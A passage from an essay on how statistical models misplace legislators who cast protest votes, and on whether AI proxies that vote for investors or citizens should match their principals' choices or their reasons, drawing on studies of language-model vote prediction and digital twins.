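The record is about 26,000 times as probable at −1, the position nearer the centre, as at −2, a difference in fit of about 10 points. The hundred loyal votes together favour −2 by a factor of only 6, because a Democrat at either position would almost certainly have cast them. Each defection favours −1 by a factor of 54. With no restriction on position, the program's estimate is about −0.88.

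Classification accuracy is 97% at both positions, because at either one the model predicts that she will always vote with the left and is wrong three times. The geometric mean probability is higher at the position nearer the centre, at 0.87 compared with 0.79. If she is in fact a far-left member who cast three protest votes, placing her nearer the centre is a mistake, yet it leaves classification accuracy unchanged and raises the geometric mean probability.

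Votes that split the Democrats would help. On a motion with a cutting point of −1.5, a vote with the left favours −2 over −1 by 2 points of log-likelihood. Six such votes would outweigh the three defections, the kind of correction Lewis expected. But the majority party's leaders largely control which bills reach the floor, and they have little reason to schedule votes that divide their own members.

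### A curve that can bend back

The standard curve can only rise or only fall from left to right, so the most liberal member has to be the most likely supporter of any bill that most Democrats support and most Republicans oppose. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) drops this requirement by using the generalised graded unfolding model, a method from psychology.

Psychologists needed such a model because people can reject a moderate statement from either side. Someone unhappy with the current level of immigration enforcement may want more or less. The model therefore starts from four responses: a nay from the left, a yea from the left, a yea from the right and a nay from the right. The record contains only the yea or nay, so the model adds the two kinds of yea together and the two kinds of nay together.

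Let d be a member's distance to the right of the point where support for the motion peaks, so that d is negative for members to the left of it. Let w be roughly how far support extends on either side of the peak, and let β again measure how sharply the vote divides members. Each response has a weight:

- nay from the left: 1
- yea from the left: e^(β(d + w))
- yea from the right: e^(β(2d + w))
- nay from the right: e^(3βd)

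The probability of a yea is the sum of the two yea weights divided by the sum of all four. Suppose support for a spending bill peaks at −1, with w equal to 1 and β equal to 4. A mainstream Democrat at −1 votes yea with probability 0.98. A Republican at 0.5 and a progressive at −2.5 each vote yea with probability 0.12. Nearly all of the Republican's nay comes from the right, and nearly all of the progressive's from the left. If the peak lies beyond the most extreme member, only one side of the curve matters, and the model behaves like the standard one. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery checked this by simulating 400 votes by 100 people who followed the standard model exactly. The two methods' estimates of these people's positions correlated at 0.999.

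Applied to 846 roll calls in the 116th House, the model placed the Squad at the liberal end of the chamber. It also moved several other progressives to the left, including Pramila Jayapal, who chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Among Republicans, the largest differences were for Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, two strong conservatives who often vote against bills they consider too moderate. For nearly 17% of the roll calls, the curve changed direction within the range of members' positions. Across both chambers from the 110th to the 116th Congress, that share ranged from about one in ten to about one in three.

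These votes are much more common than the Squad's handful of lone defections, and many are on major legislation. The defence authorisation bill for 2020 is typical. It provided $738 billion, which was less than the $750 billion President Trump wanted and far too much for Omar. Tlaib objected that it provided for new nuclear warheads, while Republicans objected to its limits on deploying low-yield ones. Although members can always find a reason for a vote afterwards, these two groups raised opposite objections on the same questions, as one would expect from the model.

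The improvement barely shows in the accuracy figures. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery fitted several other models to votes from the same House, including W-NOMINATE, the version of NOMINATE for a single Congress.

| Model | Classification accuracy | Proportional reduction in error | Position of the Squad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolding model | 96% | 0.89 | Most liberal members |
| Item response model, one dimension | 96% | 0.88 | Moderate Democrats |
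| Item response model, two dimensions | 96% | 0.89 | Moderate Democrats |
| W-NOMINATE, two dimensions | 95% | 0.85 | Far left of the party |

The accuracy of these models alone gives almost no basis for deciding whether Ocasio-Cortez is a moderate. The least accurate of the four models places her on the left, and so does one of the models tied for most accurate.

### Dissent from opposite sides of the Supreme Court

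Judges' votes help check this interpretation because judges have to write down their reasons. In *Comptroller of the Treasury of Maryland v. Wynne* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of Maryland's income tax. The majority relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that the Constitution implicitly forbids states to discriminate against interstate trade. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, two of the Court's most conservative members, dissented because they believed the Constitution contains no such rule. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Elena Kagan, also dissented, but she accepted the doctrine and thought it allowed the tax.

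The standard model of the Court estimates a nearly flat curve for this case, as though ideology had nothing to do with the justices' votes. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model estimates a curve that peaks in the middle and falls to low support at both ends, which matches the written opinions. Cases like this are fairly common. Of the 203 divided decisions between Kagan's arrival and Scalia's death, 45 produced more than one dissent.

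Even so, the unfolding model did not predict the justices' votes any better. When the researchers repeatedly hid a tenth of the votes and predicted them from the rest, both models predicted 81% correctly, with a proportional reduction in error of 0.42. The researchers take the tie as evidence that their model does not overfit. It also means that a model can describe the divisions on a court more faithfully without predicting votes more accurately.

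The results were similar for a survey, which is closer to the data an AI representative would have. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery asked 2,621 people to rate ten statements about immigration on a five-point scale. For the moderate statements, the standard model estimated flat curves and learned almost nothing from the answers, while the unfolding model distinguished between people who disagreed from the left and people who disagreed from the right. The unfolding model predicted 45% of all answers exactly, and the standard model predicted 43%. An AI that learned an investor's views from a questionnaire could make the same mistake by treating everyone who rejected a moderate climate policy as an opponent of climate policy.

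### Separating protests from preferences

The unfolding model gives two members at the same position the same chance of voting for a bill. This makes it hard for the model to distinguish Ocasio-Cortez from Barbara Lee, a California Democrat with an equally liberal record who rarely voted against her party in this way. *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) gives each member a separate tendency to protest.

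They define a protest vote as a nay from a member of the majority party who prefers the bill to the status quo, on a motion that at least 90% of the party supports. On all other votes, their model is the standard one. Where a protest is possible, the probability of a yea becomes

(1 − ρ) × Λ(β(x − α))

Here ρ is the probability that this member will vote nay in protest, whatever the bill's position. The remaining 1 − ρ of the time, the member votes as the standard model predicts. A nay can therefore be a protest or an ordinary vote, and the program estimates which is more likely. It starts with provisional positions, calculates the probability that each suspicious nay was a protest, and then re-estimates the positions, giving less weight to likely protests. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

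In the example with 103 votes, suppose that a protest was possible on every motion and ρ is 0.03. If the member is at −2, a sincere nay is so improbable that each of her three defections has a 99% chance of being a protest. For a colleague at −0.1, just left of the cutting point, a sincere nay is quite likely, and a nay has a 7% chance of being a protest. The log-likelihood of the member's record is now −13.6 at −2 and −14.0 at −1, so the defections no longer move her estimated position towards the centre. They don't show that she belongs on the far left either. If the program can also adjust ρ, the two positions fit equally well, and other votes are needed to choose between them.

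The correction greatly changed the Squad's rankings. By the 117th Congress (2021–22), the group had grown to six members after Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush joined. A standard item response model ranked them between the 56th and the 187th most liberal members of the House. Fowler and Lewis's model ranked all six among the seven most liberal, along with Jesús "Chuy" García of Illinois.

Jared Golden of Maine also broke with his party in that Congress, as the only Democrat to vote against expanding background checks for gun buyers, but the correction did not change his estimated position. Both models rank him as the most moderate Democrat in the House, and his other votes make sincere opposition to gun control plausible, so the new model treats the vote as sincere. A rule that discarded every lone defection would have made Golden look more liberal than he is.

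A similar case occurred among Republicans at the start of the 118th Congress in 2023, when the House needed 15 ballots to elect Kevin McCarthy as Speaker. A group of conservative Republicans repeatedly voted against him. They presumably did not want Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic candidate, and had no clear way to elect anyone else. If researchers code each ballot as a vote for or against McCarthy, the standard model treats his Republican opponents' votes as liberal, because every Democrat also opposed him. The model still places them on the conservative side of their party, but too close to mainstream Republicans. Fowler and Lewis's correction moves them further right.

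Very few votes are responsible for these changes. Between 1889 and 2022, a protest was possible on about 27% of bills, and those bills attracted an average of three protest votes each. That is just over 1% of the majority party's votes on them, and fewer than 1 in 500 of all votes in the House. (UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* puts the share at 1% to 3% of votes, which is closer to the rate where a protest was possible.)

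### How far the corrections hold up

Fowler and Lewis developed their model partly because the Squad's scores looked wrong, so new scores that look right are weak evidence for it. They therefore compared their results with scores based on campaign donations, which place candidates according to who gives them money. Within the majority party, the corrected scores correlated more strongly with the donation scores than the standard ones did in 20 of the 21 Congresses with data. Most of these Congresses met before anyone in the Squad was elected, which makes it harder to argue that they fitted the model to one famous case. The corrected scores also did better than the unfolding model's in 7 of 10 Congresses.

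Donations are an imperfect standard, however. Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, point out that scores from different sources separate the two parties very well but often correlate only weakly within a party. Each source mixes a candidate's general position with something specific to that source, and donations reflect donors' behaviour as well as the candidate's. A higher correlation is evidence that the corrected scores contain more of what the two sources share, but it does not establish that either source measures what a legislator believes.

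The Squad's position can also depend on what a researcher wants to measure. *Semantic Scaling* (2024), which uses language models to place politicians from text, found the group more hostile to the other party than the average Democrat. But it also placed them further right than most people would expect, because they criticise Democratic leaders more often than their colleagues do. A score in the middle may be a reasonable measure of a member's loyalty to the party leadership, but it is misleading to infer the member's views on border policy from it.

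Other statistical methods also move the Squad to the left. *ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) starts from a NOMINATE ranking that makes Ocasio-Cortez more conservative than 69% of House Democrats. Its model can add a correction to any individual vote, but each correction carries a fixed penalty, so the model uses them only where a vote fits very badly with the rest of a member's record. This moves Ocasio-Cortez to the progressive wing. *Where is the Squad?* (2025) instead detects suspected protest votes and leaves them out of the estimation. The agreement between these methods makes a calculation error less likely, but they all assume that a few votes that clash with the rest of a member's record are poor evidence of the member's position.

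That assumption is harder to check when nobody recorded the reasons. In the 58th Congress (1903–04), Fowler and Lewis found six or seven Republicans whose scores changed sharply. Edward Vreeland of New York went from the 95th most conservative member of the House to the second. The researchers suggest that these members were protesting against the new Speaker, Joseph Cannon, who was taking unusual powers. One of them, Francis Cushman, did criticise Cannon openly. But Vreeland and another member of the group later became Cannon's allies, and the researchers acknowledge that something else may explain their votes. The model can identify a nay that doesn't fit, but calling it a protest is an interpretation, and the evidence for it is much stronger for the Squad than for Vreeland.

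#### Cutting points and dimensions

Fowler and Lewis report that Poole and Rosenthal had already tried a more flexible model, which gave each motion two cutting points so that both ends could vote against the middle, and found little improvement in classification error. This result is weaker evidence against the flexible model than it sounds, because a more flexible model can gain accuracy only on votes that the simpler one gets wrong. In the example with 103 votes, even a perfect correction would add just three percentage points. Poole and Rosenthal were right that the extra cutting point was hardly worth adding to predict votes across the history of Congress, but a few votes matter much more when locating particular members in recent Congresses.

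A more serious possibility is that the "protests" are votes on a second issue. Fowler and Lewis accept that this could be true in principle, since a legislator might like a bill on one dimension and dislike it on another. But when they added more dimensions to a standard model, scores on the main dimension did not get closer to their corrected scores, and no combination of the dimensions reproduced the corrected scores. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery likewise found that a two-dimensional item response model still ranked the Squad as moderates.

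Duck-Mayr and Montgomery also tested their unfolding model on the Senate of 1972, where a second dimension clearly existed. It correctly predicted 83% of votes, no better than one-dimensional NOMINATE, while two-dimensional NOMINATE correctly predicted 87%. The unfolding model therefore doesn't seem to be simply capturing a second dimension. They concede one exception. If party loyalty were a separate dimension, and members at the extremes were the least loyal, their model could mistake disloyalty for opposition from both ends. The Squad comes close to fitting that description, and the members' stated reasons are better evidence against this explanation than any of the fit statistics.

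#### Why NOMINATE is less affected

The size of the problem also depends on the choice of standard model. NOMINATE's bell curve makes members almost indifferent between distant options, so a nay from the far left is less surprising than with squared distances and pulls the member less towards the centre. Fowler and Lewis found smaller differences between corrected and uncorrected scores when they used NOMINATE's curve, but the corrected scores still correlated more strongly with the donation scores.

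W-NOMINATE places the Squad on the left in the 116th House, but its map is odd, with most Democrats and nearly all Republicans pressed against the outer edge. In the 115th House, it places several members of the right-wing Liberty Caucus, including Massie, among the moderates. DW-NOMINATE, which links members' scores across Congresses, places the Squad among the moderate Democrats.

The bell curve can make an extreme member nearly indifferent to a bill, but it can't make her more likely to oppose the bill than support it if she is closer to the bill than to the status quo. Omar did not describe herself as indifferent to the border bill. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery argue that the Squad actively opposed such bills, so NOMINATE can estimate a member's position almost correctly and still explain her vote incorrectly.

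#### Most members and most outcomes

For most legislators, the correction makes almost no difference. In most Congresses, the majority party's corrected and standard scores correlate at close to 1. The agreement was closest in the decades after the Second World War, the period that the models' developers studied, and weakest in 1903–04 and in the three Congresses from 2017 to 2022. The results change little if the threshold for party unity is anywhere from 70% to 95% instead of 90%, or if members of the minority party can protest too. Fowler and Lewis describe the consequences for most research as modest. A proxy based on the standard model would therefore do equally well for nearly everyone, and its failures would be concentrated among the few people who vote in unusual ways.

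Fowler and Lewis also estimate that protest votes changed the result only twice, once in the 78th Congress (1943–44) and once in the 105th (1997–98). This fits Fowler's explanation to UChicago News that legislators sometimes vote no to signal dissatisfaction. If the bill is going to pass anyway, a member can send that signal without losing anything she wants from the bill.

Some protest votes come much closer to deciding the outcome. In May 2021 the House passed a bill to fund security at the Capitol by 213 votes to 212. Seo and colleagues note that Bush, Omar and Pressley voted against it because they objected to more money for the police, while Bowman, Ocasio-Cortez and Tlaib voted "present", which counts for neither side. If one of those three had voted no instead, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed. In November, all six voted against a bipartisan infrastructure bill,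 hoping to keep up pressure for a larger spending package for childcare, health care and the climate.

Researchers do not agree on why members vote this way. Some think members on the extremes want to show voters that they are true believers, while others think these members are holding out for a better bill. Fowler and Lewis found no evidence that protest voting wins members more votes, and members who did more of it appeared to raise less money once ideology was taken into account. If a vote would decide the outcome, a member who only wanted to send a signal would presumably switch to yea to save the bill, while one who was holding out might let it fail. When the bill passed comfortably, both would vote nay, so a proxy that learned only from the voting record could not distinguish them.

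## The view that matching the principal's choices is enough

A company counts votes on a shareholder proposal by adding up the shares for and against it. Two proxies that cast the same ballots for an investor have the same effect on the company, even if one has learned her opinions in detail and the other copies a neighbour who happens to agree with her about everything. If matching her choices is enough, both proxies represent her faithfully.

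Another advantage of matching is that an outsider can check it. The investor only has to fill in a sample of ballots herself, and anyone can then count how often the proxy voted differently. Grading the proxy on its reasons would require some way to find out what they are, and grading it on the investor's interests would require a theory of what is good for her.

Human representatives make mistakes too. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out in an AI Frontiers essay that voters send elected officials very coarse signals. Campaigns focus on a few issues, such as immigration, taxes and health care, and the winner has to guess what constituents want on everything else. An AI proxy that is wrong on one vote in four should therefore be compared with these officials rather than with a perfect representative.

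Many people also leave decisions unmade. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall describes California's November 2024 ballot, which had ten statewide propositions, followed by legislators, judges, school boards and water districts. The official guide ran to 128 pages. Hall writes that most voters he knows research the top of the ballot, skim a few propositions, and guess on the rest or leave it blank.

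A little arithmetic shows how much this argument can support. A blank ballot adds nothing to either side. If a proxy makes the voter's choice with probability a, it adds a vote to her side with probability a and to the other side with probability 1 − a, so its expected contribution is

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

At 75% accuracy, the proxy is worth half a vote to someone who would have left the question blank. At 62% it is worth about a quarter of a vote, and at 50% nothing. Someone who would have voted anyway loses half a vote by using the 75% proxy. The case for matching is therefore much stronger for questions people would skip than for ones they would answer. Like classification accuracy, the calculation gives every question equal weight.

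### A proxy for every voter

Schneier and Sanders expect proxies to change the ballot. If voters did not have to read several dense pages on each question, a ballot could have hundreds of items, and votes could take place more often. A proxy could also choose from a long menu of options instead of answering yes or no. In the most radical version, millions of personal proxies debate and vote in one enormous legislature, and each prompts its owner to step in on the issues the owner cares about most.

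Supporters of this view also guard against wrong guesses by testing for a match. The proxy predicts the voter's answer to a new question, then checks with the voter whether the prediction was right. Each correction improves the proxy's estimate of how often it needs to check and helps the voter judge how far to rely on it. People who tolerate fewer mistakes can set their proxy to check more often.

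Schneier and Sanders warn that the arrangement fails if attackers can hack the proxy or if it leans towards the views of the company that built it. There is some evidence that language models have political leanings, whatever their origin. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared a language model's advice to German voters with the results of a formula that finds the party closest to each voter on the issues that voter considers important. The two chose the same party for just under 70% of voters. The language model recommended the far-right AfD much more often than the formula did, and almost never recommended two left-wing parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

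César Hidalgo's proposal, augmented democracy, responds to the way candidates' programmes bundle policies together, as Vanguard's menu does for investors. Each citizen would train a software agent on their own preferences, and the agent would then express a view on each policy separately. Hidalgo introduced the idea in 2018, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026). Electing a single AI politician that claims to listen to everyone is a different idea, and it has done badly with voters. A candidate who ran as an "AI mayor" in Tama City, near Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

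### Tests on Brazilian and American voters

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea on data from Brazil's 2022 presential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 comparisons between pairs of policies, choosing the one they preferred. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models from 2023 and 2024 on half the volunteers' choices, along with details such as their age, education, location and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices.

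The best model, the small open LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70.4%. The models were given no choices by the people they were predicting, so the test measured how well a few facts about a person predict their choices. A personal agent of the kind Hidalgo proposes would have more information about the person.

Gudiño and colleagues also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always pick Lula's policies and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's policies over a policy from outside his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 such comparisons. They also scored between 65% and 77% on choices between two policies from the same candidate, where the rule makes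 no prediction. Their predictions therefore reflected more than party loyalty. However, all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and graduates better than non-graduates. Some also gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies.

Newer models do better on an easier question. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and an older open model, Llama-3.1-8B, how 10,912 survey respondents had voted in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Both models were given each respondent's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and both were right about 85% of the time. Much of that accuracy presumably comes from matching conservatives with Republicans, since the models were given each respondent's ideology and had only two candidates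 to choose from.

Even so, the models could misestimate a demographic group's Democratic vote share by ten percentage points or more. For example, in a group of 100 voters, 60 of whom voted Democratic, a model might wrongly assign 14 Republican voters to the Democrats and one Democratic voter to the Republicans. It would be right about 85 of the 100 but would report 73 Democratic votes instead of 60. Random mistakes would mostly have cancelled out. Asking the models several times and taking the majority answer did not help, because they repeated the same mistakes, and telling them to be fair doubled the error for one group. Leaving education out of the profiles worked better, cutting Claude's largest error for any educational group by 64% without lowering accuracy.

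An AI that predicts 85% of a person's choices correctly may be good enough for a single voter but not for a legislature of proxies. If a group's proxies all err in the same direction, the group could lose a vote that its members would have won.

### When people disagree with themselves

We should not expect a proxy to match every choice a person makes, because people do not always decide similar cases the same way. Suppose an investor approves nine out of ten proposals of a certain kind and rejects the tenth because of her mood or something she read that morning. A proxy with complete information about her opinions, but none about these influences, can do no better than predict approval every time, which makes it right 90% of the time.

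Researchers estimate this limit by asking people the same questions twice. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their life and their views on society. Participants also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and other questionnaires. Two weeks later they retook the surveys and gave the same answers to 79.5% of the General Social Survey questions.

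In the latest version of the study, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's original answers from different amounts of information. The researchers removed from its input the questions it had to answer. The last column below divides each score by the 79.5%.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
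| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The relative figures sound much more impressive than the raw ones, and readers often confuse the two. An earlier version of the study became known for agents that were "85%" accurate, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was 85% of people's own consistency, and the raw agreement was lower. The table shows that the relative scale is generous, since giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% on it. It is more useful to measure improvement over that guess, which has a raw agreement of 59.3%, 20.2 points below people's own consistency of 79.5%. Demographic facts supply about one of those points, and the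 interview and survey together supply 13.5, or two thirds. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, did better still, with 75.2% raw agreement, after training on other participants' answers to the same questions.

A very good proxy could exceed the 79.5%, though, because it could agree with someone's recorded choices more often than the person does. The investor who approves nine times in ten will repeat her answer only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), yet a proxy can match her 90% of the time by always approving. Another investor might have firm views on 64% of questions and toss a coin on the other 36%. She too would repeat herself 82% of the time, but no proxy could match her more often than that. People's consistency is therefore the lowest the ceiling could be.

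An interview much shorter than two hours would be enough to train a proxy. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy based on the interview alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A shorter interview matters for investors and voters who won't spend an evening on training.

The extra information did not help with decisions about money. Participants also played five economic games for real stakes, in which they had to decide, for example, how much to share with someone else or whether to trust them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28, and people who played again two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21. What people say about themselves seems to be a better guide to their other opinions than to what they do when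 it costs them something. A proxy that casts a vote is doing something closer to answering the survey, but not all of an investor's choices are of that kind. (Several of the researchers have founded or hold shares in Simile, a company that sells simulations of people.)

### How far a personal profile carries over

Systems that imitate a person using a large set of their answers are known as digital twins. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built them for more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions. Using GPT-4.1-mini, the twins predicted answers the researchers had held back with 71.7% accuracy, which is 87.7% of the participants' own consistency.

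A follow-up, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), reported far less encouraging results. The researchers invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. They scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's. If someone chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one sixth of the scale and scored 0.833.

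| Information given to the model | Average score | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The hundreds of extra answers did not significantly change the average score. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. But a correlation of 0.20 is weak, and a proxy with a correlation that low will treat people with different views much alike.

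The questions probably explain part of the difference from Park and colleagues' results. The twins had information about their owners' personalities, reasoning skills and economic preferences, and had to predict their views on topics such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods. Park and colleagues' survey and interview covered many of the same topics as the questions they were predicting. Park and colleagues also repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests with Claude Opus 5.5. With only demographic facts, its answers agreed more with those of a generic simulation (75%) than with the person's own (61%). With the interview and survey, they agreed more with the person's answers (73%) than with the simulation's (64%).

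An AI that represents shareholders would therefore need to ask them about the kinds of proposals that come up at company meetings. A general personality test would be a poor substitute. Fulay and colleagues' plan to ask investors about expected topics, such as climate policy, is consistent with this evidence but still untested.

### Agents for legislators

Language models can also forecast a vote from the text of a bill, which roll-call models don't do. Li, Gong and Jiang (2024), in *Political Actor Agent*, did this for 432 members of the US House in the 117th and 118th Congresses (2021–2024). They gave GPT-4o-mini a profile of each member with biographical details, facts about the district, the bills the member had sponsored, and 20 past votes. For each bill, the model considered what the member thought best, what the constituents wanted, and what the party leaders wanted. It predicted the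 leaders' votes first and used them to predict everyone else's.

The language model predicted between 91.3% and 92.1% of later votes correctly, depending on how the researchers divided the data. An ideal-point model that also used the text of bills scored between 80.9% and 86.1%. The best of the other models, which learned from large amounts of social media data, was within half a point of the language model when trained on 60% of the votes, but five points behind when trained on only 20%. The language model's main advantage is that it needs very little of a member's record, which would be useful for a newly elected legislator or a new investor.

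The model might have memorised some of these votes from its training data. To check, Li and colleagues replaced members' names and bill numbers with random numbers, and accuracy fell by only one point. When they swapped the names of members with opposing views, accuracy fell by less than two points. The model was evidently using the profiles, although it could still have recognised a well-known bill from its text.

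A bigger gap is that Li and colleagues compared their system with five other models but not with the simple baseline of a straight party vote, which came close to matching the spatial forecast of the Bork vote. They illustrate their system with an easy case, correctly predicting that a Republican would vote for a coin to commemorate the Marine Corps. Accuracy fell to 82.9% without the personal details, which include party, but stayed at 90.9% without the facts about the district, so the system's accuracy depended little on information about whom the member represents.

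Results from other legislatures are more modest. A 2025 study by Kreutner and colleagues, *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had a language model vote as individual members without first showing it examples. The model reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). For each voting option, the F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of actual votes that it found. A perfect forecast scores 1.

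Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, from October 2026, builds agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from two decades of votes, speeches and party documents. The system gives each agent its lawmaker's vote and prompts it to explain the position, so the thesis does not test whether the agents can predict votes. The agents then help to draft a joint statement for their party. To check how well the agents captured lawmakers' opinions, Gudiño-Rosero had them rate party press releases and compared the results with ratings based on the same lawmakers' later speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. A language model produced both sets of ratings, so neither correlation measures agreement with the lawmakers' own judgement. As in Brazil, the method worked better for people on the left, and an average over everyone would have hidden that difference.

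### Ten shareholder proposals at Stanford

*Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, describes the test closest to the investor's situation. In a course at Stanford's business school, thirty undergraduates each trained an AI agent to vote for them. Before the class, the students read ten real shareholder proposals and voted yes or no on each. The teachers did not tell them that these votes would later serve as the answer key.

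In class, each student talked to Claude about how they would vote and why. The system saved their answers in a file and inserted it into the instructions for an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The agents then voted on the ten original proposals. On average, they agreed with their students 62% of the time, and two agents matched their students on all ten.

One of the two students began with a paragraph on the issues she cared about most, including labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that Claude kept returning to subjects she had already covered. She asked for ten quick questions that she was likely to find hard and controversial, and Claude moved on to gun control and health care. The other student answered only a handful of questions, then told Claude to interview him about his values and challenge his replies. Claude occasionally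 summarised what it had learned, and he responded.

Other students tried quite different methods:

- One gave only five answers, but each was a long set of rules with exceptions. His rules on emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, but not investment funds' environmental and social criteria, which he wanted the agent to treat separately.
- Another let Claude choose the questions, then asked what it had assumed about him. It replied that he wanted transparency more than restrictions, which was right, although he had never put it that way himself.
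- A third had Claude read the newsletters she subscribed to and write a statement of her values from them.

Hall and colleagues think the two perfect scores suggest that concentrating on hard questions and arguing about the answers is a good way to train agents, though they say it needs repeated tests. They calculate a chance of about 1 in 4,600 that agents flipping coins would get two perfect scores, but for thirty agents the figure is closer to 1 in 2,500. Coin flipping is also the wrong comparison, because the average agent was right 62% of the time. An agent with that accuracy gets ten out of ten with probability 0.62¹⁰, or about 0.8%, and thirty of them would produce two or more perfect scores about 3% of the time.

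That is still unusual, but the calculation assumes that all the students were equally easy to predict. If half the agents had an accuracy of 75% and the other half 49%, the average would again be 62%, and two or more perfect scores would occur about one time in five. The two students may have found a better method, had unusually consistent opinions, or been lucky, and ten votes each are too few to tell which.

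The 62% average is also hard to interpret. Over 300 votes, it is clearly better than chance, but an agent that always voted yes would have done just as well if the students approved 62% of the proposals. Hall and colleagues do not report the approval rate. They also did not ask the students to vote a second time to see how consistent their choices were. They mention that on many issues people in the class were not sure what they thought, so the highest achievable accuracy may have been well below 100%.

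Hall had much better results imitating an institution, ISS, which is one of the two dominant proxy advisers. Hall wrote ISS's principles, such as holding boards accountable and tying executives' pay to performance, into the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4 and gave the model 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, the model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. Hall expects that further work could bring the figure close to 100%.

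ISS is easier to represent than a student. It applies general guidelines to thousands of proposals a year, so it has strong reasons to be consistent, and its principles are already in writing. The students' agents had to work out views that some of the students had not yet formed. The result may also slightly overstate the system's accuracy, because small changes in the instructions shifted the score and Hall reports no test of the final version on new proposals. Still, it suggests that an ordinary language model can closely follow a principal's views when they are settled and the principal can state them.

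### An answer to the missed votes

Someone who thinks matching is enough can accept all these failures and attribute them to gaps in the AI's information. Suppose all ten of the investor's disagreements with her AI were in her own industry. Once the AI knows about the exception she makes there, it can predict those votes too. The student hoped for the same kind of improvement when he listed his exceptions. Park and colleagues' results show that this kind of improvement is possible, since the same model scored 12 points higher with people's own accounts of themselves than with a few demographic facts.

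The same reply applies to protest votes. A language model given Omar's speeches might have predicted her vote against the border bill. If such votes are too rare to affect an accuracy score, supporters of matching can weight each vote by its importance to the principal, so that missing a protest vote lowers the proxy's score substantially.

Defenders of this view can also point out that the standard covers choices the principal would make in new situations. A standing instruction to vote with the board may match an investor's choices for years, but it will get her vote wrong as soon as the board opposes a climate proposal she supports. To match her in every such case, a proxy would have to respond to everything that affects her votes, including her job, her opinion of a particular director and whatever changes her mind. If its reasons differed from hers in a way that affected her votes, it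 would predict some of them wrongly. Tests with ten or even a few hundred votes will miss many of these cases, but on this view that is a reason to run longer tests and build better predictors, not to require anything besides accurate prediction.

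## The view that a proxy must have the principal's reasons right

A longer test helps only if it includes a vote for which the rival explanations of the person's earlier votes predict different choices. Until then, a proxy can have a perfect accuracy score and still be wrong about what she wants. Some people hold that such a proxy is already failing her, because it would vote against her real aims as soon as they called for a different vote from the aims it has attributed to her.

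### The stronger bill

Suppose a legislator wants to cut her country's emissions by 60%. Current law requires no cut, and over one session the leadership brings up ten bills that would each require a cut of about 20%. She votes against all ten because she thinks a weak law would end the pressure for a strong one.

Two proxies learn from these votes. One treats her as a moderate who is happy with the law as it is, while the other treats her as someone who rejects any cut below 40%. Both reproduce all ten nays. A later bill would require a 50% cut. The legislator wants it to pass, but the proxy that treats her as a moderate votes against it.

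That proxy would also be very confident in its mistake. If a spatial model places her ideal cut at 5%, it might give her a 12% chance of supporting each of the weak bills. Under the same assumptions, it would give her about a one in 500 million chance of supporting the 50% bill, which is much further from 5%. A proxy that consulted her only on close calls would never ask her about the 50% bill.

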